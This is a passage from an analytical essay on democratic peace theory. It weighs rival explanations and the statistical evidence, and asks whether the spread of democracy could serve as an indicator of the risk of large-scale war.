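Many researchers account for common interests by controlling for alliances in their statistical models, which in effect compares pairs of states with the same alliance status. Ray (2003), in *Explaining Interstate Conflict and War*, argues that this can hide a real effect of democracy. If democracies tend to ally with each other, and allies tend not to fight, then democracy causes peace through alliances. A model that holds alliances constant removes that effect, so democracy seems to do nothing.

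The arithmetic shows why the data alone cannot settle this. Call democracy A, peace B and alliances C, and write r for the correlation between any two of them. The correlation between democracy and peace that remains after controlling for alliances is:

(r_AB − r_AC × r_BC) / √((1 − r_AC²) × (1 − r_BC²))

In Ray's abstract example, r_AB (democracy and peace) is 0.4, r_AC (democracy and alliances) is 0.6 and r_BC (peace and alliances) is 0.8. The numerator of the partial correlation is then 0.4 − (0.6 × 0.8), or −0.08, so the positive link between democracy and peace vanishes once alliances are controlled for. If alliances were uncorrelated with democracy, r_AC would be zero, and controlling for alliances would instead raise the correlation from 0.4 to 0.67.

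The formula doesn't include which factor came first, so the link between democracy and peace vanishes whether alliances cause both, which would refute the theory, or democracy causes alliances that then cause peace, which would support it. The researcher has to decide between these explanations on other grounds.

Ray thinks the decision is easy for alliances, because it is implausible that an alliance between two states makes both democratic. He concedes in a footnote that a state allied to a democracy may be more likely to become one. That concession is more important than its place in a footnote suggests, because after 1945 the United States and its allies occupied West Germany and Japan, oversaw the writing of their new constitutions and then protected them for decades.

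### A leading power that supplies both peace and democracy

Patrick McDonald (2015) argues in *Great Powers, Hierarchy, and Endogenous Regimes* that the peace among democracies since the First World War is a by-product of the settlements that great powers make after major wars. These settlements affect later conflict by creating new states, changing which states are subordinate to which great power, and influencing what kind of government they have. A leading power such as the United States then keeps order among its followers, many of which are democracies because it wanted them to be.

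McDonald supports this with several tests. He finds that the statistical link between democracy and peace varied widely between great-power orders, and broke down when he changed the research design in ways his theory suggested. He also finds that great powers foster both peace and similar regimes among the states under them. According to the Strauss Center's *McDonald Takes on Democratic Peace Theory* (2015), he thinks earlier studies relied too much on narrow historical periods and unusual countries, and neglected the causes of democracy.

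The timing of democratisation fits this account well. Many countries became democracies soon after 1918, 1945 and 1989, when a great power or a whole bloc had collapsed. Even Ray, who defends democratic peace theory, thinks researchers are wrong to assume that democracy has the same effect in every period.

However, a hierarchy does not keep the peace by itself. The Soviet Union also imposed its form of government on its neighbours, and in 1956 it invaded Hungary, a member of its own alliance. The Correlates of War Project counts the invasion as an interstate war. If the American order was more peaceful than the Soviet one, that may be because its leader and most of its important members were democracies.

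The best way to separate the effect of democracy from that of hierarchy would be to look at democracies outside the American order. India was one during the Cold War. In December 1971, Richard Nixon sent an aircraft carrier group into the Bay of Bengal to put pressure on India, which was at war with Pakistan. Jarrod Hayes argued in 2012 that Nixon found it hard to present India to Americans as a threat because they saw it as a fellow democracy. McDonald's critics need evidence like this, but they have little of it because there have been so few stable democracies outside the American order since 1945.

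### Open markets

Economists and philosophers have thought since at least the eighteenth century that commerce makes war less attractive, and Kant agreed with them. Erik Gartzke argued in *The Capitalist Peace* (2007) that economic conditions explain what researchers had attributed to democracy. He gave three reasons why capitalist countries should fight each other less:

- **Development.** A rich country's wealth lies mostly in skills, services and capital, which an invader cannot easily seize. Conquering land gains it little.
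- **Open finance.** If a leader makes a serious threat, investors may pull their money out of the country. A leader who keeps threatening anyway is paying a visible price, which does the same work as Fearon's audience costs, but with investors in place of voters.
- **Similar interests.** Countries that want the same things from the international system have less to fight about.

Gartzke started with a standard model of militarized disputes between 1950 and 1992, in which democracy reduced the risk. He then added measures of each country's income per head, how freely money could move across its border, and how similarly the two governments voted at the United Nations. For the first two measures, he used the lower of the two countries' scores, on the theory that the less capitalist country determines the risk. With these measures included, the effect of democracy was no longer distinguishable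 from zero.

In a 2005 report on economic freedom, Gartzke estimated that it was about 50 times as effective as democracy at reducing violent conflict. This ratio means little, because if a model puts the effect of democracy close to zero, almost any other effect will be many times larger.

Dafoe (2011), in *Statistical Critiques of the Democratic Peace*, reran Gartzke's analysis and found that the result depended on three questionable choices:

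1. **Missing cases.** Gartzke's models left out certain communist countries and all years before 1966. A statistical model normally drops every row that lacks a value for one of its variables, so adding a variable with patchy data can change which countries the model compares.
2. **Regional controls.** These make the model compare pairs of states mainly within the same part of the world. Democracies cluster in a few regions, so the controls can absorb much of the difference between democratic pairs and others.
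3. **Time.** Two states that fought recently are more likely to fight again than two that have been at peace for decades. Dafoe found that Gartzke's model allowed for this in the wrong way.

Dafoe concluded that the link between democracy and peace remains one of the most robust in the study of international relations. *Robustness of Empirical Evidence for the Democratic Peace* (Imai and Lo, 2021) supports that conclusion. In one set of tests on Gartzke's variables, only financial openness in the 1980s could have explained the link away, and only for militarized disputes.

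These replies show that Gartzke did not explain the democratic peace away, but open markets may still have an effect of their own. It is also hard to tell whether open markets or democracy came first. Investors may prefer countries whose rulers are bound by law, in which case open finance is partly a result of constitutional democracy, and Ray's warning applies. Gleditsch (2020), in *Toward a Social-Democratic Peace?*, suggests instead that markets may help to produce democracy, which then produces peace, in which case both would matter a great deal.

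The First World War is the obvious objection to any theory of peace through commerce, since Europe's economies had become closely connected by 1914. Gartzke and Yonatan Lupu answered in 2012 that the countries that started the crisis, such as Austria-Hungary and Serbia, were much less connected than Britain, France and Germany. This may defend the theory as a claim about pairs of states. But it is not very reassuring about large-scale war, because alliances still drew in the well-connected countries, and the same could happen to democracies.

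### Economies built on contracts

Michael Mousseau offers a different economic explanation, based on how people earn a living. In many poor countries, people depend on a patron or group leader for jobs and protection, so they learn to be loyal to their own group and distrust outsiders. In what Mousseau calls a contract-intensive economy, people depend on agreements with strangers. They therefore want a state that enforces contracts impartially, and they come to value equal rights and elected government. They also want other countries to be stable and prosperous, since those countries are potential customers. Mousseau argues that this kind of economy produces both democracy and peace.

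In *The Democratic Peace Unraveled*, Mousseau (2013) measured how contract-intensive an economy is by how much life insurance people buy. A life insurance policy pays out only after the buyer is dead, so buyers have to trust that the company will pay or that a court will make it. He analysed most countries from 1961 to 2001 and found that having a contract-intensive economy predicted peace better than anything except whether two countries were neighbours. With this measure in the model, he found no evidence that democracy causes peace.

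The main problem was missing data. Dafoe, Oneal and Russett found that Mousseau had statistically estimated more than 90 percent of the values for his central variable because no actual figures were available. They also found that he had miscoded the outcome and measured joint democracy in a misleading way. They ran 144 versions of the model that took life insurance into account, and found strong support for the democratic peace. In 2018, Mousseau argued again that contracts explain the peace better than democracy does.

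Life insurance also probably doesn't measure what Mousseau wants it to. Thorsten Beck and Ian Webb, whose insurance data he used, found that income, inflation and the development of banks predicted how much life insurance people bought, while the rule of law did not. His variable may therefore mostly measure wealth. Mousseau's economic explanation is more interesting than Gartzke's as a theory of how societies produce both democracy and peace, but the evidence for it is weaker.

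### Settled borders

Most wars are between neighbours, and neighbours often fight over territory. Douglas Gibler argues that once neighbours have settled their border, they have little left to fight about, and that this also makes it easier for them to become democracies. His argument has several steps:

1. A country whose neighbour claims some of its land needs a large army close to home.
2. The ruler can use the same army against opponents inside the country.
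3. Citizens who fear losing their land or homes rally behind a strong leader and become less tolerant of dissent. Opposition parties find it hard to criticise the government.
4. When the border is settled, the government no longer needs so large an army, and citizens no longer need a strong leader for protection. Democracy now has a chance.

If this is right, most democracies have peaceful neighbours because their dangerous disputes ended before they became democracies. Gibler tested the idea in *Bordering on Peace* (2007) by taking a standard model of conflict between pairs of states and adding measures of how stable their border was likely to be. With these included, joint democracy had no pacifying effect from 1946 to 1999.

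Johann Park and Michael Colaresi reran the analysis in 2014 and found that joint democracy still reduced conflict after controlling for stable borders. Gibler replied that their result came from pairs of states that do not share a border. He maintained that joint democracy made no significant difference between neighbours until their border was settled.

The order of events supports Gibler's account better than the regressions do. Andrew Owsiak and John Vasquez studied pairs of neighbours that both eventually became democracies. In 75 percent of these pairs, the countries had settled their border at least 35 years before both were democratic, so joint democracy cannot have caused those settlements. Neither the alliance argument nor the capitalist one has such clear evidence about what came first.

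Democracy still seems to matter when borders are settled. Many autocracies also have settled borders, but Owsiak found in 2019 that democracies with settled borders have fewer and less severe disputes than other states with settled borders. Peru and Ecuador, which disputed their Amazon border until 1998, suggest that democracy can matter even without a settlement. Goldsmith, Semenovich and colleagues (2017), in *Political Competition and the Initiation of International Conflict*, point out that Peru never started a conflict with a democratic Ecuador while Peru's own politics were highly competitive. After a war in 1941, it started three such conflicts when its politics were less competitive. The border was unsettled the whole time, so it cannot explain the difference, but this is only one pair of countries and a handful of conflicts.

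Goldsmith and colleagues also tested their theory on almost a million cases from 1951 to 2006 in which one state could have started a crisis with another. They checked their results against the capitalist, territorial and great-power explanations and still found strong support for the democratic peace. This is probably the best single reply to the rival accounts taken together. But the data don't cover how crises turn into wars, and they begin after the United States had built its postwar order. McDonald could fairly object that they come from the period when the effects of democracy are hardest to separate from those of American leadership.

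### What the rival accounts mean for the indicator

An indicator can be useful without being a cause. A falling barometer doesn't cause a storm, but it helps predict one because both depend on air pressure. Similarly, the number of democracies could track the risk of war even if democracy itself did nothing to prevent war, as long as the number rose and fell with whatever does keep the peace. Each rival account suggests a different way the number could stop tracking that risk.

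| What keeps the peace | What to watch | How the number of democracies could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Power and vital interests | Military balance; clashes over things both sides consider vital | Two democracies could clash over a vital interest while the number stays the same |
| A common enemy | The strength of the threat; alliances | The number could rise because the enemy collapsed, just as the reason for unity disappears |
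| A leading power | The power of the United States and its commitment to its allies | Democracies could survive for years after their protector had withdrawn |
| Open markets or contracts | Restrictions on capital and trade; income | Countries could close their economies without changing how they choose their leaders |
| Settled borders | Active territorial claims | Democracy could decline for domestic reasons while every border stays settled |

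The last case would be a false alarm. Hungary's government, for example, has weakened its courts and press since 2010, but this has not reopened border disputes with its neighbours. A fall in the number of democracies would be more worrying if it followed new territorial threats, since Gibler expects those to make countries more authoritarian. Anyone using the indicator would therefore need to find out why democracies were declining, because the cause can't be inferred from the number alone.

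The number of democracies may also be a delayed indicator. If joint democracy follows settled borders by 35 years, a rise in the number of democracies partly reflects disputes that ended a generation ago. The delay is more dangerous if, as in McDonald's account, American power keeps the peace. A decline in that power could quickly raise the risk of war while elected governments in Europe and Asia continued much as before, so the indicator would not change when a warning would be most useful.

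One advantage of the rival accounts over democratic peace theory is that most of them also apply to countries that are not democracies. Gleditsch notes that East Asia has had no interstate war since 1979, and attributes this more to economic development and integration than to democracy. Nuclear deterrence may also have helped keep the major powers from fighting. The United States and China are not both democracies, so joint democracy does not protect them from war with each other. If Gartzke is right, new barriers to investment between the two would make war more likely, but the number of democracies would not reflect the added risk.

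## The case for using the spread of democracy as an indicator of war risk

In December 2013, Carl Shulman, a researcher on catastrophic risk, published a list of measurable things that might indicate how charitable projects affect the very long run. A project that improves schools in one country may also change incomes, politics and technology decades later, and nobody can observe directly whether it has made civilisation safer. The list includes income per head, test scores, life expectancy, economic ties between countries and the spread of democracy.

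His candidate indicators for international peace included the number of nuclear weapons, the number of nuclear-armed states, how often armed forces go on high alert, and scores on democracy indexes. The only reason he gave for including democracy was democratic peace theory. He meant the list as a starting point for discussion and offered no formula or test.

Wars between major powers are so rare that counting them reveals little about whether the risk is rising or falling. If the chance of such a war were 1 percent a year, the chance of fifty years without one would be about 60 percent. If the risk were 2 percent a year, the chance of fifty years of peace would still be about 36 percent. A long peace therefore can't show which risk is the real one, so an indicator that changes more often would help. The spread of democracy could be such an indicator. If democracies don't fight each other,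 then the more countries become democracies, the fewer pairs of countries are left that could start a large war.

Shulman warned that any of his measures may stop correlating with the outcome it stands for if someone deliberately pushes it up. He also thought that measures of good institutions are hard to separate from other good things about a country and that their definitions may be politically biased, but he still considered them plausible and useful for prediction.

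### Other versions of the proposal

The political scientist Rudolph Rummel had published a much bolder version in 2002, the *Democratic Peace Clock*. Midnight means that nobody lives in a democracy, and noon means that everybody does and the world is at peace. Each additional percentage point of the world's population living in a democracy moves the clock forward 7.2 minutes. (Rummel's page gives 58.2 seconds, apparently a mix-up with the percentage of people who lived in democracies in 2000.) The clock stood at 3:43 in 1950, 6:59 in 2000 and 8:15 by mid-2006.

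Rummel's own account of how democracy spreads peace doesn't fit a clock that moves evenly. He thought that the 31 percent of the world's population living in democracies in 1950 was too little to make the world as a whole more peaceful, and that the main effect came in the 1980s. If so, the clock had moved almost four hours towards peace before democracy had any such effect. His evidence came from a single half-century, after 1945, in which deaths from war and mass murder fell while democracy spread. Incomes, trade and the number of nuclear weapons also grew in that period.

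The clock's forecasts were far too optimistic. Rummel extended the curves from three datasets and projected that 90 percent of states would be democracies by 2022 and all of them by 2025. George Modelski and Gardner Perry fitted an S-shaped curve to the share of the world's population living in democracies, and expected it to reach 90 percent only in 2075 or well into the next century.

A more careful treatment is by Barnes and Buhl (2021), in *Towards a longtermist framework for evaluating democracy-related interventions*. (Longtermists give great weight to effects on people in the far future.) They wrote it in about three weeks as interns at the research organisation Rethink Priorities, and they wanted to compare projects that support democracy rather than to track the risk of war. They divide liberal democracy into seven features:

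- competitive elections
- a voting system that reflects what voters want
- policies that reflect what voters want
- participation
- well-informed voters
- liberalism, meaning the rule of law, individual rights and limits on government
- inclusion, both in who may vote and in whose interests count

They then ask how each feature affects several goals, including avoiding conflict between great powers. Features that give voters more control should make war less likely if voters dislike war more than their leaders do, and more likely if voters are keener on it. Barnes and Buhl lean weakly towards the first view. They also suggest that liberalism, with its habits of deliberation and tolerance, may matter more for peace than voting does.

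Barnes and Buhl start from the premise that democracies have fought fewer wars than other states, which most studies do not support. Their list of features is more useful for an indicator, because a single democracy score can hide changes that matter for war. For example, a government could keep elections competitive while weakening the courts. If they are right about liberalism, an index based mainly on elections would miss the damage.

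Related claims by some organisations support the proposal less than they seem to. The Westminster Foundation for Democracy (2026), a British body that promotes democracy, commissioned an evidence review that describes democratic states as "less likely to go to war". This is again a claim about democracies in general, not about pairs of them. The Global Governance Forum's *Putting Risk on the Agenda* scores 163 countries and finds that closed autocracies face nearly double the catastrophic risk of liberal democracies. But its index measures each country's vulnerability to many kinds of disaster, including disease and economic collapse. It also counts the quality of government towards the score, so part of the advantage of democracies is built into the index.

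A narrower version of the indicator would count only the nuclear-armed states that are constitutional democracies. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *It is now 85 seconds to midnight* (2026) expresses a similar idea. It describes the rise of nationalistic autocracy, including in several nuclear-armed countries, as a "threat accelerant" that makes nuclear and other dangers harder to reverse. But it also says that the rise of autocracies is not an existential threat in itself, and it does not propose counting nuclear-armed democracies.

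### Why democracy could be a good indicator

Democracy is easier to track than most things that might affect the risk of a world war. Anyone can download new scores for nearly every country each year, and some indexes go back far enough to show how widespread democracy was before both world wars.

The indicator also rests on one of the best-supported findings in the study of war, although Gleditsch points out that distance, wealth and alliances account for more of the variation in interstate war over the past two centuries than democracy does. Distance helps to explain why Bolivia has never fought Chad, but it hardly changes, so it can't show whether the world is becoming more dangerous. Wealth and alliances do change, which makes them more serious alternatives to democracy as indicators.

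Another advantage is that the share of democracies usually changes slowly. Few countries change regime in any one year, so a single unusual election has little effect, and this year's figure is a good estimate of next year's. Rummel's forecasts show that the share is not as predictable decades ahead.

The number of democracies also changes too slowly to warn that a particular crisis is about to escalate. It was practically the same before, during and after October 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union came close to nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba. At best, the spread of democracy could track the background level of risk from one decade to the next.

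### States, people or output

The simplest version of the indicator is the share of states that are democracies. *The Systemic Democratic Peace* (McLaughlin 1997) related this share to the proportion of states fighting interstate wars, so the idea appeared in scholarship well before Shulman's list. A share is better than a count because the number of democracies can grow just because countries split. When Czechoslovakia broke up in 1993, one democracy became two, but Europe was no more democratic than before.

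Counting states has the weakness of weighting them all equally. If the United States stopped being a democracy, the share of democracies would fall by as much as if Iceland did.

Counting people instead of states gives large countries more weight. According to Our World in Data, about 2.3 billion people lived in democracies in 2023, roughly 1.3 billion in electoral democracies and a billion in liberal ones. But this measure depends heavily on how researchers classify a few large countries. India has more than a sixth of the world's population, so its classification would move a population-based version of Rummel's clock by about two hours, while changing a count of states by only one.

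A third possible indicator is the share of world output that democracies produce. Nathan Calvin calculated it back to 1980 from Polity's regime scores and the International Monetary Fund's output figures. He posted the results in a comment on *Is democracy a fad?* (Garfinkel 2021), which argues that the spread of democracy may be temporary. Calvin found that the share rose until about 2000 and then began to fall, largely because China's economy grew so fast.

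China was an autocracy throughout, so this version can fall without any country changing its regime. That would be a fault in a measure of how widespread democracy is, but it may be an advantage in an indicator of the risk of large-scale war, because the balance of power between democracies and autocracies plausibly affects whether an autocracy thinks it can win. But output is only a rough measure of power. At market exchange rates, a strong dollar alone makes the democracies look more powerful.

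In the model Kadera, Crescenzi and Shannon built in *Democratic survival, peace, and war in the international system*, conflict increases at first as democracies grow stronger relative to autocracies, and declines only after they pass a threshold. Their data supported the model's implication that more democracies survive when democracies are strong and fewer when there is much conflict. If that is right, war can reduce the number of democracies as well as be affected by it, so a fall in the indicator might be a result of war rather than a warning of it.

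### Counting pairs

None of these versions measures what democratic peace theory is actually about, which is pairs of states. Suppose *k* of the world's *n* states are democracies. If one picks a state at random, the chance that it is a democracy is *k*/*n*. The chance that a second state, picked from the rest, is also a democracy is (*k* − 1)/(*n* − 1). The share of pairs in which both are democracies is therefore:

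k(k − 1) / (n(n − 1))

When there are many countries, the share of pairs in which both are democracies is close to the square of the share of countries that are democracies. Gleditsch uses the same reasoning to point out that if half of all countries are democracies, the theory rules out war in only a quarter of pairs.

The table shows what this means in a world of 200 states, which form 19,900 pairs.

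| Democracies | Both democracies | Mixed pairs | Both autocracies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 (10%) | 190 (1%) | 3,600 (18%) | 16,110 (81%) |
| 90 (45%) | 4,005 (20%) | 9,900 (50%) | 5,995 (30%) |
| 110 (55%) | 5,995 (30%) | 9,900 (50%) | 4,005 (20%) |
| 180 (90%) | 16,110 (81%) | 3,600 (18%) | 190 (1%) |

If the share of states that are democracies falls from 55 to 45 percent, the number of pairs in which both states are democracies falls by about a third. Anyone who tracks only the share of democratic states will therefore underestimate how quickly the zone of peace shrinks.

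The table also shows that mixed pairs, which are the most likely to fight, are as common when 45 percent of states are democracies as when 55 percent are. The fall in democracy has replaced 1,990 democratic pairs with 1,990 pairs of autocracies. How much this adds to the risk of war depends on how often autocracies fight each other, which is left out of most discussion of the democratic peace.

Gleditsch lists the six deadliest interstate wars between 1815 and the early 2000s: both world wars, the wars in Korea and Vietnam, Japan's war with China, and the war between Iran and Iraq. Non-democracies started all six, and the original targets were also non-democracies, though democracies joined several of the wars later.

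Six wars are not many, and most states have been autocracies for most of the period. If a quarter of states are democracies, about 56 percent of pairs consist of two autocracies, so all six wars would fall in such pairs by chance about 3 percent of the time. Even that figure exaggerates the evidence, because states don't fight opponents drawn at random from around the world. The classification of the Vietnam War is also disputed, since several studies treat the United States as having started the interstate war in 1965. Still, the pattern gives some reason to think that additional pairs of autocracies are dangerous even if the number of mixed pairs stays the same.

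The formula's result also depends heavily on the definition of democracy. For 2001, Rummel counted 121 electoral democracies among 194 states, but only 86 of them were liberal democracies, which are closer to the usual meaning of constitutional democracy in this debate. The share of all pairs that were democratic was 39 percent under the wider definition and just under 20 percent under the narrower one. Switching definitions therefore changes the share of democratic pairs about twice as much as the fall from 55 to 45 percent does. An indicator has to use the same definition throughout, or a change of definition could be mistaken for a change in the number of democracies.

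### Pairs that could actually fight

Most wars are between neighbours, so the location of democracies also matters. Gleditsch notes that democracies tend to cluster in the same regions, which makes the risk of war there very low.

A hypothetical example shows how much the location of democracies can matter. Suppose there are two regions of ten countries each, half of the twenty countries are democracies, and countries can fight only within their own region. If all the democracies are in one region, 45 of the 90 possible pairs are democratic and none are mixed. If each region has five democracies, only 20 pairs are democratic and 50 are mixed. The share of democracies is the same in both cases, but the second has far more of the pairs that are most likely to go to war.

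A better indicator would therefore count only pairs of states that are neighbours or include a major power, as Maoz and Russett did. It could also give more weight to pairs of powerful states, since a war between two small neighbours is unlikely to kill millions of people unless other states join. It would be harder to explain than the share of democracies, and somebody would have to decide which states are major powers, but it follows much more directly from the theory.

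Counting only nuclear-armed states would take this further. The nine such states form only 36 pairs. If five were democracies, ten pairs would be democratic, and losing one democracy would reduce that to six. The count would change sharply with the changes that matter most, but it would also depend on how researchers classify two or three countries.

### Trying to raise the number

The spread of democracy could indicate a lower risk of war without causing it. *Democracy Promotion as an EA Cause Area*, an essay written for effective altruists, who try to find the most effective ways of doing good, argues for promoting democracy partly on the ground that it would promote peace and reduce global catastrophic risks. Shulman's warning applies to this argument. If settled borders or American power keep the peace, an outside push for elections may raise the number of democracies without making war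 less likely.

Pressure can also make the measurement worse. Suppose that rich countries give aid only to governments that hold elections, a kind of support for democracy that Barnes and Buhl mention. The aid would give rulers a reason to hold elections that satisfy foreign observers, but no reason to allow independent courts. Gleditsch found that many new democracies had little respect for civil and political rights behind a façade of elections. As an index counts more such countries as democracies, we can infer less about peace from its total.

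How a country becomes a democracy may also affect the risk of war. President Bill Clinton argued in the 1990s that support for democratisation would be an antidote to war. Mansfield and Snyder, in *Democratic Transitions, Institutional Strength, and War*, object that the decade brought both democratisation and chronic nationalist conflict. They accept that a world of mature democracies would probably be more peaceful, but they think Clinton overlooked the dangers of the transition. Other researchers have found that moves away from democracy are probably at least as dangerous, so the risks of democratisation don't justify letting a failing democracy collapse.

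The invasions of Afghanistan in 2001 and Iraq in 2003 are the most extreme examples of the problem. Establishing a democracy was one of several aims in both. Even if Iraq had quickly become a stable democracy, the indicator would have improved because of an interstate war, which is the kind of event it is supposed to help avoid. West Germany and Japan became lasting democracies under occupation, but only after the deadliest war in history. Gleditsch reports that most supporters of democratic peace theory have strong reservations about military intervention on behalf of democracy.

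Forecasters can still use the spread of democracy to track the risk of large-scale war, because tracking it does not change it. But governments and donors try to change it, so anyone using the indicator needs to know how much of a rise came from those efforts.

### What the proposal depends on

Even if nobody interferes, the indicator is only as good as the answers to several questions:

- **Is the link between joint democracy and peace robust?** If it disappears under reasonable changes to the data or the statistical model, there is little reason to expect the number of democracies to track anything.
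- **Does the effect extend to the whole world?** Gleditsch and Håvard Hegre showed in 1997 that, if the usual findings about pairs and individual countries are right, the spread of democracy must at first produce more war. McLaughlin, in an article with Gates and Hegre (1999), *Evolution in Democracy-War Dynamics*, gave a reason for optimism once there are enough democracies. They argued that the rules democracies follow among themselves then become more common in international relations generally, which could restrain autocracies as well.
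- **Has the indicator worked recently?** Democracy has lost ground in many countries since about 2010. If the proposal is right, the risk of war should have risen as well, and for reasons connected with that decline.
- **Do the nuclear-armed states need a count of their own?** Deterrence may already prevent war between them, in which case their form of government might matter less than it does elsewhere. Or it might matter more, because a few leaders control the weapons that could kill the most people.
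- **Does the number improve forecasts?** A correlation in past data is not enough. Someone who knows the share of democracies would have to predict large wars better than someone who knows only how often they have happened before, and the past offers very few large wars on which to test this.

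## How strong is the statistical link between joint democracy and peace?

David Spiro argued in 1994 that the absence of war between democracies is weaker evidence for a democratic peace than it seems. Wars are rare, and democracies were also rare for most of the past two centuries, so there might have been no wars between them even if democracy had no effect.

### Could it be luck?

A calculation with invented numbers shows how to check whether luck could explain an absence of wars between democracies. Suppose the data contain 20,000 rows in which both states are democracies, and other pairs go to war once in every 5,000 rows. If democracy made no difference, we would expect 20,000 / 5,000 = 4 wars between democracies. The chance of seeing none would be about e⁻⁴, or 1.8 percent, so luck would be a poor explanation. With only 5,000 democratic rows, we would expect one war, and the chance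 of seeing none would be 37 percent.

Spiro mostly analyzed one year at a time, and found that chance alone would usually produce about zero wars between democracies. Bruce Russett correctly replied in 1995 that hardly any pattern could reach statistical significance in so little data. If one expects 0.1 wars between democracies each year, a single year without one has a probability of 90 percent and is not statistically significant, but forty such years in a row have a probability of only 1.8 percent.

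Adding up the years this way has the same problem as Babst's test, though, because the pairs in a world war are not independent. Suppose three of the four expected wars in the example come from a single world war, and the fourth stands for unrelated wars. The chance of no unrelated war is e⁻¹, or 37 percent. If every pair of democracies had decided separately whether to fight in the world war, the chance that none did would be e⁻³, or 5 percent. But if one alliance put all the democracies on the same side, that chance may have been around 50 percent. The chance of no wars at all is then 0.37 × 0.5, or about 18 percent, ten times the original figure.

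Nobody knows how many independent events the data contain, so exact significance levels in this field deserve little trust. The best remedy is to look at militarized disputes as well as wars, since most disputes weren't part of a world war.

### Distance, power and time

Even if democracies fight each other too rarely for luck to explain, the reason might have nothing to do with democracy. Costa Rica and New Zealand would be at peace whatever their governments were like, because they are far apart and neither could do the other much harm. Researchers therefore use regression models to compare pairs of democracies with other pairs of countries that are about as far apart and have a similar balance of power.

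In an influential 1992 test, Stuart Bremer considered distance, alliances, relative power, wealth and several other conditions together, and still found that democracy reduced the risk of war. Halvard Buhaug repeated the analysis with newer data in *Dangerous Dyads Revisited* (2005) and found that the evidence that democracies are more peaceful in general depended on Bremer's measure of democracy.

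Buhaug also checked whether Bremer had failed to account properly for the dependence between one year and the next. If France and Belgium are at peace this year, they will very probably be at peace next year, so forty peaceful years are not forty independent pieces of evidence. Most researchers now deal with this by including in their models the number of years since the two states last fought, or by modelling how long peace lasts. Buhaug tried three such methods and got results fairly similar to Bremer's.

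Adding controls can also create problems, such as the missing cases that Dafoe found in Gartzke's models. A simple check is to rerun the old model on only the cases with data for the new variable. If the effect of democracy disappears in this smaller sample, the missing cases are responsible rather than the new variable.

### Comparing each pair with itself

Statistical controls can only account for factors that somebody has measured. Gary King argues in *Proper Nouns and Methodological Propriety* (2001) that even if we knew the distance, power, alliances, trade, growth, past disputes and democracy scores of every pair of states, we would still expect Iran and Iraq to fight more than the United States and Mexico. The model is missing something about each pair's history, and if that also affects whether the two states are democracies, the estimated effect of democracy will be wrong.

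In 2001, Donald Green, Soo Yeon Kim and David Yoon proposed comparing each pair of states only with itself at other times, using what statisticians call a fixed-effects model. Anything about a pair that never changes, such as an old hatred or a mountain range between the two countries, can't affect the comparison. The model tests whether a pair has fewer disputes when both states are democracies than when at least one is not.

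Green and colleagues found that joint democracy then made no difference. King put their results and those of their critics on a common scale, and added estimates he had made with Langche Zeng. The figures show how many times as likely a dispute becomes when a pair's democracy score falls from 5 to −5, so 1.0 means democracy has no effect.

| Comparison | Years | Relative risk |
|---|---|---|
| Between pairs | 1951–92 | 1.8 |
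| Between pairs, allowing for past disputes | 1951–92 | 1.7 |
| Within each pair | 1951–92 | 1.0 |
| Within each pair | 1885–1992 | 1.4 |
| Within each pair, allowing for past disputes | 1885–1992 | 1.7 |
| Within each pair | 1951–65 | 0.9 |
| Within each pair | 1965–85 | 0.8 |
| Within each pair | 1985–92 | 6.0 |

The main problem with the within-pair comparison is that it excludes every pair that never had a dispute. In the data of Green and colleagues, that is 2,877 of the 3,075 pairs. Comparing such a pair with itself can't show whether joint democracy makes disputes less likely, because the pair had no disputes at any point in the period. Only 198 pairs are left, and 116 of those had a single dispute.

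In *Throwing Out the Baby with the Bath Water* (2001), Nathaniel Beck and Jonathan Katz call the conclusion that democracy has no effect "simply nonsense". They draw an analogy to a study in which 10 of 100 people without a gene develop cancer, compared with 50 of 100 people with it. The gene is clearly associated with a higher risk. But if the researchers drop everyone who stayed healthy, the remaining 60 people all have cancer, and the researchers can no longer see the difference between the 10 and 50 percent rates.

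Oneal and Russett, in *Clear and Clean* (2001), similarly object to discarding the long record of pairs that lived in peace. When they ran the within-pair comparison on data going back to 1885, some of the effect returned. France and West Germany show why the longer period might matter. Both were democracies throughout the period after 1951, so the shorter data contain no change in regime to compare. The longer data include their conflicts from before Germany's first democracy and from before its second.

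King concluded that Green and colleagues had found a serious problem but not a good solution. He thought the best remedy would be to measure whatever makes some pairs of countries more hostile than others. Beck and Katz suggested models that let each pair have its own underlying tendency to fight without discarding the pairs that never do. These models need an assumption about how those tendencies vary, so they protect less well against hidden differences, but that is a reasonable tradeoff to avoid discarding more than 90 percent of the pairs.

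The critics were right to reject the claim that democracy has no effect, because the data were too thin to support it. But someone using the indicator needs to know whether the risk of conflict rises when a country stops being a democracy. Following the same pair of countries over time comes closer to answering that question. Comparing different pairs, such as Norway and Sweden with Iran and Iraq, can't answer it directly. The evidence on this question is weaker than the famous finding suggests.

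The estimates for separate periods are also odd. Within pairs of countries, democracy apparently had no effect for more than thirty years, then made a sixfold difference between 1985 and 1992. Many countries became democracies in those years, which gives the comparison more changes to measure, but the Cold War was also ending. King found that the effect was much more stable over time in comparisons between pairs.

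### Wars as a network

Another kind of dependence arises because states choose their enemies partly based on who else is fighting. Suppose two democracies, A and B, are both in conflict with an autocracy, C. Attacking B would help C, so A has a reason to leave B alone that is unrelated to B being a democracy. This reason is not visible in the row for A and B in an ordinary table of pairs, because their conflicts with C are in other rows.

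Benjamin Campbell, Skyler Cranmer and Bruce Desmarais argued in 2018 that democracies rarely fight each other because they often share an enemy, and states tend not to fight their enemies' enemies. Democracies and autocracies fight each other a lot, so two democracies will often have an autocratic enemy in common. Once the researchers included the tendency not to fight an enemy's enemy in a network model, they found no support for a separate effect of joint democracy.

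This is a more precise version of the common-enemy argument that covers actual conflicts in any period, not only the Soviet threat. But Ray's warning about alliances applies here too, since democracies may share enemies *because* they are democracies. The argument also doesn't explain why democracies and autocracies fight so often.

In an earlier network study covering 52 years of conflict, Cranmer, Elizabeth Menninga and Peter Mucha sorted countries into clusters by trade, shared membership of international organisations and joint democracy. They then tested how well the divisions between clusters predicted the amount of conflict in the world. Joint democracy added little to the prediction. The University of North Carolina's announcement of the study (2015) reported that there may be no such thing as a democratic peace, but that goes too far, because the result is evidence about the systemic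 claim and two democracies could still be very unlikely to fight each other.

### How strong a hidden cause would have to be

No study can measure every confounder that critics might suggest. Kosuke Imai and James Lo addressed this problem in *Robustness of Empirical Evidence for the Democratic Peace* by asking how strong an unmeasured confounder would have to be to explain the whole link between joint democracy and peace. Their method doesn't assume any particular regression model.

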